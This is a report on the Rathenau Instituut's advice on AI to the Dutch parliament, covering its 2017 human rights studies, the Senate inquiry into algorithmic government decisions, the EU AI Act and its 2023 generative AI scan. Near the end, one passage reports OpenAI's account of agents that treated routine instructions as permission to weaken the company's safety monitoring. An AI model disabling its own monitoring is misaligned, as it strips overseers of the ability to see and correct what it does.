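# The Rathenau Institute's technology assessment and advice on AI to the Dutch parliament

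## The institute's task and its 2017 reports on robots and human rights

The Rathenau Instituut is a publicly funded research institute in The Hague that studies the effects of science and technology on society and informs the Dutch parliament about them. It began in 1986 as the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA). In 1994 it took the name of Gerhart Rathenau, who had chaired an advisory group on the social effects of microelectronics and argued for this kind of work in 1980.

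In a 2009 decree, the *Instellingsbesluit Rathenau Instituut*, the education ministry gave the institute the task of contributing to public debate and political judgement on questions raised by science and technology, including ethical and legal questions. The ministry named in particular the European Parliament and both chambers of the Dutch parliament: the directly elected Tweede Kamer (House of Representatives), which can amend bills, and the Eerste Kamer (Senate), which can only pass or reject them. Since 2005 the institute has also studied how the Dutch science system works.

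The institute has no legal personality. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) employs its staff, manages it and must safeguard its independence. If the institute and KNAW disagree about that independence, either can take the dispute to the minister, who may appoint a mediator with the power to bind both. The minister, who funds the institute, also appoints the board, on the board's own nomination, and can comment on the work programme but not veto it. The board must account each year for what it did with those comments.

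The Rathenau Institute had an income of €7.1 million in 2025, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). The education ministry supplied €6.0 million of this through the academy. The other €1.1 million came from outside clients, including other ministries and the EU's research programme. This outside income equalled 18% of the basic grant, below the 20% ceiling that the institute sets itself. About 60 people work there, according to *Lid voor ons bestuur*, the institute's notice for a vacancy on its board.

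The Rathenau Institute produces long research reports and shorter Rathenau Scans of emerging technologies, such as the 2025 scan of neurotechnology for the interior ministry. Before a debate, it may send members a "message to parliament", a short paper with recommendations. Its researchers also answer questions at round tables in the Tweede Kamer and hold citizen dialogues. On a Saturday in November 2025, fifty people from Friesland and Flevoland met in Lemmer to discuss how digitalisation affects democracy.

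The institute's studies share a method called technology assessment, which uses research and public dialogue on a technology's social effects to inform political decisions about it. The institute weighs the technology against public values such as privacy, autonomy, equal treatment, safety and human dignity. For example, when the Tweede Kamer asked how online tracking works and how it affects such values, the researchers described the trade in users' data and set out the risks to privacy, security and democracy. They also sketched alternatives, including advertising based on a web page's content instead of the visitor's history, and left the choice between them to the politicians.

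### Human rights in the robot age

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), not a Dutch body, commissioned and paid for the institute's first large study of AI and human rights. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU, that drew up the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR). PACE consists of members of national parliaments, who address recommendations to the Committee of Ministers, where the governments decide. In September 2015 PACE appointed the French member Jean-Yves Le Déaut to report on AI and human rights and asked the institute for a background study.

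*Human rights in the robot age* (Van Est and Gerritsen, 2017) starts from a gap in the law. The Oviedo Convention of 1997 protects human dignity in biomedicine, where technology enters the body. Wearables, social media and robots mostly stay outside the body, but they measure people, build profiles from the measurements and use the profiles to influence what people do next, which produces new measurements. Van Est and Gerritsen thought this loop deserved the same attention from human rights lawyers, and found that it had received very little.

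The institute carried out a desk study between July 2016 and April 2017, relying mainly on documents from international organisations. It examined six technologies: self-driving cars, care robots, e-coaches (apps and wearables that advise people how to live), AI that sorts people into groups, AI in the courts, and virtual and augmented reality. It did not claim that the study was complete. The cases show how a technology can affect a human right, but they seldom show how often this happens.

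Van Est and Gerritsen give privacy the most space. They discuss the protection of personal data using the example of care robots that can register an older person's face or emotions. The European Court of Human Rights interprets the right to private life broadly enough to include personal autonomy. Under this right, they discuss a 2012 experiment in which Facebook and Cornell University researchers altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users to influence their emotions, without informed consent. A psychologist running such an experiment would have been bound by a professional code, and Van Est and Gerritsen asked the Council of Europe to clarify whether technology firms should follow the same codes. Care robots also raise questions about the right to family life, which in human rights law covers forming relationships generally. The Dutch robot Alice asks its users whether they have been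 in touch with their relatives lately, but another user might come to mistake such a robot for a grandchild.

The example for human dignity is My Spoon, a feeding robot. Some users felt it gave them back their dignity because they could eat without help, while older people in South Korea hated having bowls right in front of their mouths. Such a device's effect on dignity can depend on its design and the user's culture.

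AI affects the right to property because manufacturers can disable or restrict connected devices, such as robots, printers and tractors, after selling them. In 2009, Amazon deleted copies of Orwell's *1984* from its customers' e-readers. Self-driving cars raise questions of safety and liability. On the industry's scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), van Est and Gerritsen found the law fairly clear at the lowest levels, where the driver is in control, and expected responsibility to shift to the manufacturer at the highest. Responsibility is less clear at levels 3 and 4, where the driver and the software share the work. Tesla held the driver responsible at these levels, while Volvo promised to accept full liability whenever its cars drove themselves.

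On freedom of expression, van Est and Gerritsen examined how Google and Facebook select what people read. They cited researchers who had found no empirical ground for strong worries about "filter bubbles". They illustrated discrimination with American car insurance. Journalists at ProPublica had found higher premiums in minority neighbourhoods than in others with similar accident costs. The insurers disputed this, and customers could not check who was right without the insurers' data and formulas. The right to a fair trial is at issue in the software that American courts use to estimate the risk a defendant poses. Reporters had found bias against African Americans in it, though van Est and Gerritsen noted that its real effect was less clear. They wanted minimum norms for any court that uses AI, so that each country would not devise its own.

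### The two proposed rights

Van Est and Gerritsen thought existing rights needed to be more precise in two areas. They proposed a right not to be measured, analysed or coached, and a right to meaningful human contact.

One argument for a right not to be measured, analysed or coached is that people can no longer avoid tracking by switching off a device, as they once could with a computer. When Dutch consumers complained that shops followed them through their phones' Wi-Fi signals, two members of the cabinet answered in 2014 that they should turn the phone off. That advice fails once sensors sit in cars, streets and living rooms and work from a distance, often unnoticed. A second argument is that politicians debate each new device or incident separately and mostly let security or economic interests prevail, so anonymity gradually erodes without any single decision to abolish it. On this reasoning,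 only a general right puts the burden on whoever wants to measure.

The accumulation argument is the better of the two because it explains why case-by-case balancing can go wrong even when each balance looks reasonable. But the right is very wide. Read literally, it would let people refuse a census or a speed camera. Van Est and Gerritsen set no limit on it, and formally recommended only that the Council of Europe clarify "to what extent" privacy implies such a right.

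The authors based the idea of meaningful human contact on the demand for "meaningful human control" that scientists had made in the debate on autonomous weapons. Some work, such as raising children and caring for older people, depends on human contact, which may be lost if a machine takes over. They cited research on solitary confinement, on the health of older people who lack company, and on the inability of care robots to make up for that lack. But solitary confinement differs greatly from life in a care home, where a robot can lift a patient out of bed without the nurse having to leave. The authors also reported studies in which Paro, a robotic seal, seemed to improve nursing home residents' mood and strengthen the bonds between them. Together, this evidence supports a right to keep some human contact much better than it supports keeping robots out of care.

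To all this they added a main recommendation: a new convention on human rights in the robot age, modelled on Oviedo.

### What PACE and the governments did with it

Le Déaut took up both rights. His report, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (Le Déaut, 2017), thanked the two authors and devoted a chapter to their proposals. PACE then adopted a recommendation on 28 April 2017. Readers easily confuse this recommendation with the institute's study, because the institute printed it in the study's opening pages, but the two texts differ on important points. The Committee of Ministers replied in October, in the Council of Europe's *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017).

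| Subject | Van Est and Gerritsen | PACE, April 2017 | Committee of Ministers, October 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring and coaching | A right not to be measured, analysed or coached | Guidelines on new rights to refuse profiling, location tracking and influence by a "coach" | Notes the proposal; points to data protection rules in preparation |
| Human contact | A right to meaningful human contact, in care and beyond it | A choice of a human over a robot, for older and disabled people in care | Asks its human rights committee to consider the concern in 2018 |
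| New treaty | A convention on human rights in the robot age | No such call; wants the existing data protection treaty updated without delay | Negotiations on that update continue |
| AI in court | Minimum norms | A common framework of standards | No specific answer |
| Liability | Guidelines on dividing it among maker, seller, user and others | Humans remain responsible in all circumstances | Points to transparency rules and to existing guidance for business |

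In *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017), PACE went further than most parliaments would have by raising the recognition of new rights at all. But it placed them in a list of subjects for guidelines, narrowed human contact to a choice for people in care, and dropped the new treaty. Some of the text's firmest language did not come from the institute. For PACE's legal affairs committee, the Latvian member Boriss Cilevičs drafted the passage on human responsibility and a paragraph against the automated selection of people for targeted killing. Cilevičs (2017), in an opinion under the same title, also argued that Article 3 of the ECHR, the ban on torture and degrading treatment, might apply if robots replaced human contact completely, a legal argument that van Est and Gerritsen had not made.

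The governments committed themselves to little. They agreed with the "general thrust" of the recommendation, but said only that they had noted the proposals for new rights and that current work would deal with some of them. The only concrete follow-up concerned care. In June, the human rights steering committee had offered to look at the matter when it reviewed an earlier recommendation on the rights of older people (Council of Europe, *CDDH comments on the Parliamentary Assembly Recommendation 2102(2017)*, 2017), and the ministers accepted.

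### Whether existing law was enough

That reply rests on an objection to the whole proposal, that privacy and data protection law already provides the needed protection. The objection has considerable merit. Article 8 of the ECHR protects private and family life, and the Strasbourg court has extended it to autonomy and personal development. Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, was under revision. The committee in charge of it pointed out that the new version would let people object when software alone made a significant decision about them without considering their views, and would let them ask for the reasoning. Van Est and Gerritsen themselves described their two rights as elaborations of existing ones.

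They concluded that data protection law leaves gaps around the new technologies, so a company could follow every data protection rule and still interfere with private life. The law applies only to data about identifiable people, but a website can test and steer its visitors without knowing who they are. It relies heavily on consent, which means little when dozens of devices ask for it or none do. Its limits on automated decisions cover only "significant" effects, and a series of small nudges may never have such an effect. Someone who is charged more than the next customer without being told does not know that there is anything to contest.

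So the objection succeeds against much of "measured" and "analysed", where the law gives people real powers, even if they struggle to use them. It is weaker against "coached". It hardly applies to human contact, because no rule about data determines whether a person or a machine washes a patient. That leaves Article 8, but a right that a court might one day derive from it is of little use to a care home planning next year's staffing.

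No later treaty has adopted either right in its original wording. The closest text to the right not to be measured is a revised Council of Europe recommendation on profiling, which does not bind governments. According to Allen & Overy's *Council of Europe updates recommendation on profiling to align with Convention 108*, online services should let people opt in or out and choose between purposes where profiling rests on consent. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans AI that manipulates people into significant harm, which covers the worst forms of coaching but not ordinary fitness apps.

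The idea of a treaty had more success. In October 2020 a PACE committee called for a "legally binding instrument" on AI, possibly a convention, as Justicia's *Establishing a 'legally binding instrument' for democratic governance of AI* (2020) reported. The Committee of Ministers adopted a Framework Convention on AI on 17 May 2024, according to the chronology in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. In the Council of Europe's final draft, the drafters expressed concern about surveillance that erodes privacy and individual autonomy, but they included neither of the proposed rights. Van Est and Gerritsen had asked for such a treaty seven years before the convention was adopted, but this does not show that they caused it, because by 2020 many others wanted binding rules for AI.

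The institute also sent the Dutch parliament a message, *Bescherm Mensenrechten in het Digitale Tijdperk* ("Protect human rights in the digital age"), suggesting that members test new bills against human rights and offering the study as a guide.

### "Urgent Upgrade" and the Senate

The institute had published another report, *Urgent upgrade* (Kool, Timmer and colleagues, 2017), in February 2017, three months before the human rights study. It followed a motion by Senator Arda Gerkens, which the Eerste Kamer backed on 23 September 2014. The motion, a non-binding request to the government, asked the cabinet to have the effects of digitalisation investigated because the senators suspected that it was putting important values at risk.

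The report's central finding, set out in the foreword to the Dutch edition, *Opwaarderen*, was that government, regulators, companies and society at large were not yet equipped for the ethical questions that digitalisation raised, and that this put privacy, equal treatment, autonomy and human dignity under pressure. Privacy had its own regulator, the Dutch Data Protection Authority, but autonomy and human dignity had none.

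In a message to parliament about the report, the institute asked for five things:

- a cabinet-wide vision on digitalisation and the protection of fundamental rights;
- a stronger role and position for regulators;
- a "digitalisation agreement" in which companies, government and civil society would set down their responsibilities;
- a national dialogue on digitalisation and public values;
- a periodic check-up, in both chambers, on how the governance of digitalisation was going.

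The Tweede Kamer reacted within days, although the request had come from the other chamber. On 10 February 2017 Jeroen van Wijngaarden (2017), a member for the liberal party VVD, proposed that the justice committee ask for a cabinet response, and attached a newspaper article about the power of technology companies. The response took thirteen months, during which there was a general election and a long cabinet formation. On 9 March 2018 the interior minister, also on behalf of four colleagues, answered *Urgent upgrade* and PACE's human rights study, which the government had not commissioned, in a single letter. The Tweede Kamer filed it under *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2018).

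The cabinet announced, among other things, a working group of several ministries, according to a later government letter to the Eerste Kamer. Such a group could prepare the vision the institute wanted, but it gave regulators no new powers. Two committees of the Eerste Kamer (2018) sent the minister further questions on 17 April, and the minister answered on 25 June.

In September 2018 the institute published a sequel, *Doelgericht digitaliseren* ("Digitalising with a purpose") (Kool, Dujso and van Est, 2018). In its accompanying message to parliament, the institute saw a reversal in the Dutch debate, from treating technology as a gadget that brings progress by itself to emphasising public values that should guide its development (Rathenau Instituut, 2018). This was its own interpretation of a debate it had been trying to change. A month later the Senate committees and the minister were still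 exchanging letters about the two 2017 reports.

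## Advice on algorithmic decisions by government and on the EU's AI Act, from 2020

In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and made them pay back large sums, often over small paperwork errors. Tens of thousands of families got into serious financial trouble. Software helped select whom officials investigated, and the law parliament had passed left those officials almost no room to consider a family's circumstances. In December 2020 a committee of the Tweede Kamer published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which held the legislature responsible alongside the tax authority and the courts. Members of both chambers now had to ask how they had approved rules without seeing their effects once officials and computers applied them.

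### The working group and the institute's first note

The Eerste Kamer had begun its own inquiry three months before. In September 2020 its justice committee set up a working group on AI, at the initiative of Gala Veldhoen of the green party GroenLinks and Jeroen Recourt of the Labour party PvdA. Veldhoen later gave two reasons, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid*, the record of the closing debate. One was AI's role in the benefits scandal. The other was SyRI, a system that searched government data for people who might be committing fraud. A court had stopped SyRI in February 2020 because its intrusion on people's rights was out of proportion to its benefit to society. The working group's eight members each came from a different party and included Arda Gerkens, whose 2014 motion had led to *Urgent upgrade*.

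The Eerste Kamer asked the institute for support and contributed to its first note in March 2021. The institute's *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* ("Grip on algorithmic decision-making by government") describes two kinds of software. Rule-based systems follow "if, then" instructions written by people, and the Dutch government has long used them to award benefits, grant permits and collect traffic fines. Learning systems, which government bodies had used for about five years, find patterns in large amounts of data and calculate probabilities, such as the chance that someone has committed fraud. Either kind can make a decision by itself or prepare one for an official, and some systems combine both kinds.

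The institute was mainly concerned about how laws are turned into code. Some laws are so exact that a programmer can almost copy them. For example, the rules on how much income a debt collector must leave a debtor give amounts and formulas for each type of household. Other laws require judgement. An authority that wants to withdraw a permit must decide which defects are serious enough, and a programmer who automates the decision has to settle this in advance. Parliament debates such a choice when it is in a bill, but never sees it when it is only in the code. Learning systems make the choice even harder to see, because they derive from the data which characteristics count. A developer can inspect the program and still not know why it gave one person a higher score than another.

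Automation also leaves officials less room to make exceptions for unusual cases, and errors can spread between databases. If the vehicle authority or a municipality supplies a wrong entry for the police's number-plate register, officers may stop the same driver repeatedly. The National Ombudsman had held the police responsible for repairing such errors, but agencies often cannot correct them in all the connected systems at once. Learning systems may also discriminate even if developers leave out ethnicity, because a postcode can stand in for it.

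The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) only partly covers government use of algorithms. It sets safeguards for decisions that software makes entirely on its own, but does not make clear which safeguards apply to the many government systems that only assist an official. Police analyses of streets and neighbourhoods fall outside its definition of profiling because they do not target individuals.

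### What a senator should ask

The institute proposed four subjects for the senators to discuss with experts, which amount to four questions about a bill:

- **Does a law provide for the system?** The police ran their Crime Anticipation System, which predicts where crimes will occur, under an existing law on police data. The Eerste Kamer therefore never voted on it.
- **Is the intrusion on people's rights proportionate?** Senators need evidence that the system works and that a less intrusive method would not do.
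- **Can people intervene?** An official must be able to depart from the software's result, and regulators must be able to detect a system that works badly.
- **How will parliament keep watch afterwards?** Circumstances change, and software has effects that nobody foresaw.

Parliament usually votes before anyone has built the system, so the evidence needed to answer the last question, on proportionality, does not exist yet. The institute noted that there was little sign that SyRI had improved fraud detection, or that predictive policing worked better than traditional methods. The Eerste Kamer cannot amend a bill, so senators who want such evidence later must obtain a promise of it before they vote.

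An invented bill shows how the questions work. Parents pay part of their childcare costs and the government pays the rest. Software calculates the benefit and gives each application a risk score, and officials investigate the highest scores. The bill states that parents who have not paid their share lose the benefit. One family has costs of €10,000, receives €8,000, and can prove that it paid €1,800 of the remaining €2,000. If the programmer applies the rule strictly, the family must return all €8,000. It returns only €800 if the programmer reduces the benefit in proportion, because it has paid 90% of its share. A senator who asks what the law provides for would want to know which formula the software will use and why the bill does not state it.

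To judge proportionality, the senator needs figures on the risk score. If 1,000 out of 100,000 applications are fraudulent, and the score flags 80% of these and 5% of the honest ones, officials will investigate 800 fraudulent applications and 4,950 honest ones. About six in seven investigations will then concern an honest family. Checking the same number of applications at random would find only about 58 frauds, so the score helps. Whether it helps enough depends on what an investigation involves. A request for a receipt is a nuisance, but a family whose payments stop during the investigation may lose its childcare.

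Human intervention then depends on whether the official can see why a score is high and is allowed to ignore it, and whether the family can explain itself to someone with the power to change the outcome. Finally, the senator could ask for a trial, yearly error rates, and a sunset clause, under which the law expires unless parliament renews it.

### The expert meetings and the concluding note

The working group met three academics in May 2021, and the Eerste Kamer then held three meetings for all its members on 5, 12 and 26 October. The institute drew up a long list of experts, made the final choice with the working group, and commented on the speakers' papers and slides. Eight of the 75 senators attended the first meeting, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van drie deskundigenbijeenkomsten* (2021). At that meeting, the computer scientist Catholijn Jonker explained why developers like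 learning systems despite their opacity, using the example of two teams that had tried to make a computer fly a small aircraft. One team of thirty people spent three weeks writing down what pilots know, and its system still could not fly. The other had a computer learn from a pilot at the controls, and it flew within a day. Jonker also mentioned discussing with the institute whether to keep a slide on how hard it is to find out what a neural network has learned, which stayed in the presentation.

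The institute collected the experts' proposals, with some reflections of its own, in a concluding note of 26 September 2022, *Algoritmische overheidsbesluitvorming*. Some experts favoured stricter laws, while others expected more from better scrutiny of bills. The institute left the choice to the senators.

The proposal on explanations was among the most detailed. French law requires authorities to tell people how much an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, which data it used, where the data came from, and how much weight each factor had in their case. Dutch courts had already ruled that authorities must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind such systems on their own initiative. Several lawyers wanted the legislature to put the requirements into law, including for simple rule-based systems, which can be so large and poorly documented that their results are hard to explain.

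The institute also argued against leaving everything to others. It held that EU law left national parliaments plenty to do, and it rejected the common view that technology moves too fast for legislation. It pointed out that problems such as explaining AI decisions had existed for years, and that companies adapted their technology to laws such as the GDPR.

### The state secretary's reply

The justice committee sent both notes to Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, on 5 October 2022 and asked for an answer by mid-December. Van Huffelen replied on 16 February 2023, in a letter that the committee published in the Eerste Kamer's *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (2023). She thought the options fitted the cabinet's policy well but that it was too early to say whether any gaps remained. Her answers on the individual options show a weaker fit.

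| Option in the institute's note | Van Huffelen's reply |
|---|---|
| Compulsory impact assessments, with a report on the results | Supports the duty; undecided whether the public or only regulators should see all results |
| Legal requirements for explaining decisions | Existing law already requires authorities to give reasons; a further duty remains open |
| A ban on some AI decisions without human intervention | Human intervention is not always necessary or useful |
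| A regularly updated evaluation document for assessing bills | Could be a good aid |
| Closer cooperation between parliament, ministries and agencies | Full support; offers staff for technical briefings |
| A permanent committee on digital affairs | A good idea |
| More support for parliament | For the chamber itself to decide |
| A yearly "data budget" showing the government's data flows | No separate budget; a chief data officer in each ministry and better records instead |
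| Compulsory evaluation of AI-related laws | Regular evaluation is desirable; current policy already allows sunset clauses |

On human intervention, van Huffelen was thinking of large numbers of simple decisions in which the law leaves no choice and an official would only cause delay. This is convincing for speeding fines but less so for childcare benefits, where the law had also left officials little choice, with the results that parliament was now trying to understand. The option in the note was also narrower than the one she answered, because it concerned learning systems whose decisions nobody can properly explain. The government had guidelines against authorities using such systems when the consequences for people are considerable, but guidelines are weaker than a statutory ban.

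### The debate of March 2023

The chamber debated the matter on 21 March 2023. Van Huffelen had written that there was "in fact already" a framework for algorithmic decisions, made up of data protection law, human rights and the general principles of good administration. Veldhoen objected that hundreds of tax officials had worked with a list of suspected fraudsters and, despite those principles, none had raised the alarm. She wanted every decision to state whether an algorithm had played a part, and to be invalid if it did not. Recourt made the related point that people who do not know that software was the deciding factor against them cannot challenge it. Van Huffelen answered that such a decision is not automatically void but that a court can annul it on appeal, which helps only people who appeal and so leaves Recourt's objection unanswered.

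Senators tabled eight motions. Three of them had the most bearing on the institute's questions.

Recourt asked the government to set out which tasks in a democratic state people must always perform themselves, and to test policy and legislation against this. He had in mind, for instance, a judge's verdict, which AI may help prepare but should not pronounce. In the motion on legislation, Veldhoen asked for a study of a new procedure in which the legislature itself writes the framework for the code, so that parliament can debate it along with the bill. Van Huffelen did not object to either motion, but warned that IT systems could not be ready before the law was. Both motions passed on 28 March, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (2023). The liberal VVD voted against Veldhoen's motion.

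The motion by Greetje Prins, of the Christian Democratic CDA, went furthest. It asked the government to submit any automated decision-making with a high impact on human rights to both chambers, even where an existing law already allowed it. This would have covered cases like the police's crime prediction system, which had not been submitted because an existing law allowed it. Van Huffelen advised against the motion and explained why on 30 March in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023). She argued that municipalities and provinces should not have to submit their systems to the national parliament because they account to their own councils, and that prior approval would obstruct the agencies' work. She instead offered a dialogue between both chambers, the agencies, the courts and the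 regulators.

The objection about municipalities is sound, though Prins could have met it by limiting the motion to national bodies. Van Huffelen's other example, SyRI, is awkward for both sides. She cited it to show that the checks worked, since a court had struck down a system with a basis in law. But parliament had approved that legal basis. Submitting a system to parliament protects nobody if members do not ask the right questions, which was the problem the institute's notes addressed. Prins held the motion over.

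### The committee, and the research that did not start

*Motie van het lid Veldhoen c.s.* (Veldhoen, Recourt and Koffeman, 2023) had also proposed a permanent committee on digital affairs for the next parliamentary term. Gerkens opposed it in the debate, fearing that knowledge would stay within a small group, a risk the institute's second note had also reported. Gerkens preferred to strengthen the staff who support all committees. Veldhoen thought the chamber needed a group of members to take the lead for some years, and postponed the motion.

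After the Senate elections of 2023, Veldhoen, Prins and three others made the proposal again. The chamber accepted it on 16 January 2024, with the VVD, PVV, SP, SGP and JA21 against (Eerste Kamer, *Stemming brief Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid*, 2024). This is the clearest practical result of the inquiry. The institute had put the idea in the chamber's papers, but so had the invited experts, and Veldhoen also pointed to the Tweede Kamer's committee, which had existed since 2021.

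The new committee held an expert meeting on the national digitalisation strategy in February 2026, with Veldhoen as chair (Eerste Kamer, *Verslag van een deskundigenbijeenkomst*, 2026). A month later, it and the economic affairs committees reported that they had proposed a formal scrutiny reserve on the EU's Digital Omnibus (Eerste Kamer, *Brief van de voorzitters van de vaste commissies voor Digitalisering*, 2026).

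The study that Veldhoen's other motion had requested went much more slowly. In July 2025, more than two years after the vote, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025) planned to combine it with the dialogue that van Huffelen had offered Prins, and to hold the dialogue at the end of the year. On 18 December a new state secretary, E. van Marum, reported that the ministry had not yet commissioned the study because suitable research organisations lacked capacity, and the dialogue had to wait as well (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025).

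The justice ministry's research centre, the WODC, was to take on the commission. Senators had meanwhile put new questions about the quality of legislation, which the government answered on 17 February 2026 in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026). In an internal note on that letter, ministry officials advised leaving the substance until the cabinet responded to the WODC study, which they expected in the first half of 2027, four years after the motion. This timeline is poor evidence for the institute's view that legislation can keep up with technology, though the view may be right.

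### The AI Act

While the senators were preparing their expert meetings, the EU was negotiating the AI Act, on which the Dutch cabinet had come to rely. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021. It sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, including systems that assess people's right to benefits, must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Most other uses face no new obligations. During the negotiations, the EU added separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

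When the institute commented on the draft AI Act in September 2021, one of its points concerned influence that people do not notice. The Commission had proposed to ban AI that uses subliminal techniques to distort behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. The final Article 5 is broader in most respects. It also covers purposely manipulative or deceptive techniques, distortion that nobody intended, and financial harm. But the harm must be "significant", and the system must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The small nudges that worried van Est and Gerritsen would therefore probably remain legal.

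The rules on impact assessments changed more. The draft required developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, but did not require the authorities using those systems to examine the effects on fundamental rights. The institute's concluding note of 2022 set out the option of a broad assessment that would be reported to the legislature. Van Huffelen replied that the cabinet would keep pressing in Europe for a prior assessment of human rights risks, and welcomed a version of the text in which the member states had strengthened this requirement. Article 27 of the final act requires public bodies to assess, before they first use a high-risk system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do and how people will oversee it. They report the results to a regulator, not to parliament. The European Parliament had included this duty in its negotiating position in June 2023, and many organisations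 had called for one, so its similarity to the option in the institute's note is not evidence that the institute influenced the act.

The act moved away from the institute's advice on rule-based software. The institute had warned, citing the benefits scandal, that such software can also endanger human rights. The Commission's draft defined AI broadly enough to include much of it, but the final act excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A program that applied an all-or-nothing repayment rule to every family could therefore fall outside the act. The Netherlands can still regulate such programs itself, as the institute had pointed out.

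Some senators were also dissatisfied with the act's rules on human oversight. The act requires that people can supervise high-risk systems, but it does not generally forbid decisions without human intervention. In the 2023 debate Recourt called this "a weak second-best solution". The act does give people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role. This right was absent from the draft and resembles part of the French rule.

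Dutch ministries had agreed in 2022 to assess the human rights impact of new high-risk systems without waiting for the act. Van Marum expected the European duty to apply from August 2026, though the Digital Omnibus has since made parts of that timetable uncertain. He also promised to tell the Eerste Kamer before the end of 2026 whether the government would make the Dutch assessments more binding.

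## The generative AI scan and its use in parliament, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. In April 2023 the Tweede Kamer adopted a motion by Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) and Queeny Rajkowski (VVD) asking the government for a single vision on generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code on request. The interior ministry, not parliament, commissioned a study of the technology from the Rathenau Instituut. The study, *Generative AI*, came out in December 2023, and in English in March 2024.

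The scan was a short study based on a literature review, workshops and interviews with eight experts, most of whom worked on ethics, law or governance. One was a professor of AI, and none worked for a company that builds generative AI models. Few researchers had yet measured what generative AI does in practice, so the institute relied mainly on the expectations of scientists, companies and journalists. It also had no time to analyse existing policy fully, which limits the conclusions that can be drawn from its policy options.

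### How the institute explained the technology

A language model calculates which word is most likely to come next, so after "The Pope believes in" it would probably produce "God". The Rathenau Instituut described five steps in making one. Developers collect huge amounts of text and images, filter them, and train the model to find patterns in them. They then adjust it for particular tasks, partly by having people judge its answers, and build it into a product such as a chatbot. The breakthrough was the transformer, a type of model that calculates which parts of a text matter for the meaning of a word and processes the text in parallel instead of word by word.

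Generative AI models can give fluent answers that are wrong. When Google introduced its chatbot Bard in the Netherlands, the chatbot named Hugo de Jonge, a Christian Democrat minister, as the lead candidate of the liberal VVD. Models also copy prejudices from their data. If developers train new models on the faulty output of old ones, quality may decline further, which researchers call model collapse. As with other learning systems, even the developers do not fully understand how these models work.

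The explanation contains some mistakes. The institute estimated that GPT-4 has between 1.75 trillion and a quintillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The upper figure is implausibly high, since a quintillion parameters at two bytes each would fill two million terabytes. The institute also wrote that a chatbot shown how to solve a sum will know how to do it in future. But a conversation does not change the model's parameters, and nothing from it lasts unless the company stores the exchange or later trains on it. This matters for privacy because the risk to a user's data depends on what the company does with it afterwards.

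### The opportunities, and what models can do now

The institute grouped the opportunities of generative AI into four roles: a learning tool, a production tool, a solver of complex problems, and an experience, as when someone talks to a chatbot for company. In education it can write lesson material or adapt a text to a pupil's level. In medicine it can summarise records and help search for drugs among 10²³ to 10⁶³ possible molecules. One study of customer service found that AI suggestions helped inexperienced staff most, because the system had learned from the best employees.

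The Rathenau Instituut raised doubts about most of these examples. Teachers may lose the time they save because they have to check the output. Meta withdrew Galactica, its model for scientists, within days because of errors and bias. Users of the mental health app Koko rated messages lower once they learned that a machine had helped write them.

Three years later, some of the doubts about AI's abilities are out of date. The institute reported that experts disagreed on whether a statistical system could represent concepts and causes, and that no suitable tests of abstract reasoning existed. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version that a computer can check step by step, as it described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October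 2026). Such a model can clearly reason about waves, though philosophers can still dispute whether it understands them.

The institute also thought it "very much in question" how far people could hand over tasks to AI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested this with real freelance projects. The best AI agent did 2.5% of them at least as well as a professional. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

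The institute's best-known statement about generative AI's abilities, that it was not good enough for medical diagnosis, is harder to test. Gommers and colleagues reported in January 2026 that, in a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. But that software only reads mammograms, so the trial provides little evidence about chatbots.

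The warning that developers cannot fully predict their own systems has held up well. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

### Known risks and new ones

The Rathenau Instituut's main conclusion was that generative AI amplifies the known risks of digitalisation and adds new ones. The known risks included discrimination, disinformation, threats to privacy, environmental damage and the power of technology companies. For example, the institute argued that developers already struggled to keep discrimination out of learning systems, and that nobody could guarantee an unbiased language model because the methods for cleaning data work only on smaller datasets.

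The institute named these risks as new:

- **Loss of ownership.** Companies train models on the work of writers, artists and programmers, who may then have to compete with the result.
- **Changes to work.** Earlier automation mostly replaced routine tasks, while generative AI can also take over the tasks of office and knowledge workers.
- **Disruption of human development.** People may fail to learn skills they hand over, lose social skills by talking to chatbots, or produce art that increasingly resembles what already exists.
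- **Influence on science.** Universities cannot afford to train the largest models and have little access to the companies' data, so they can hardly check the companies' claims.

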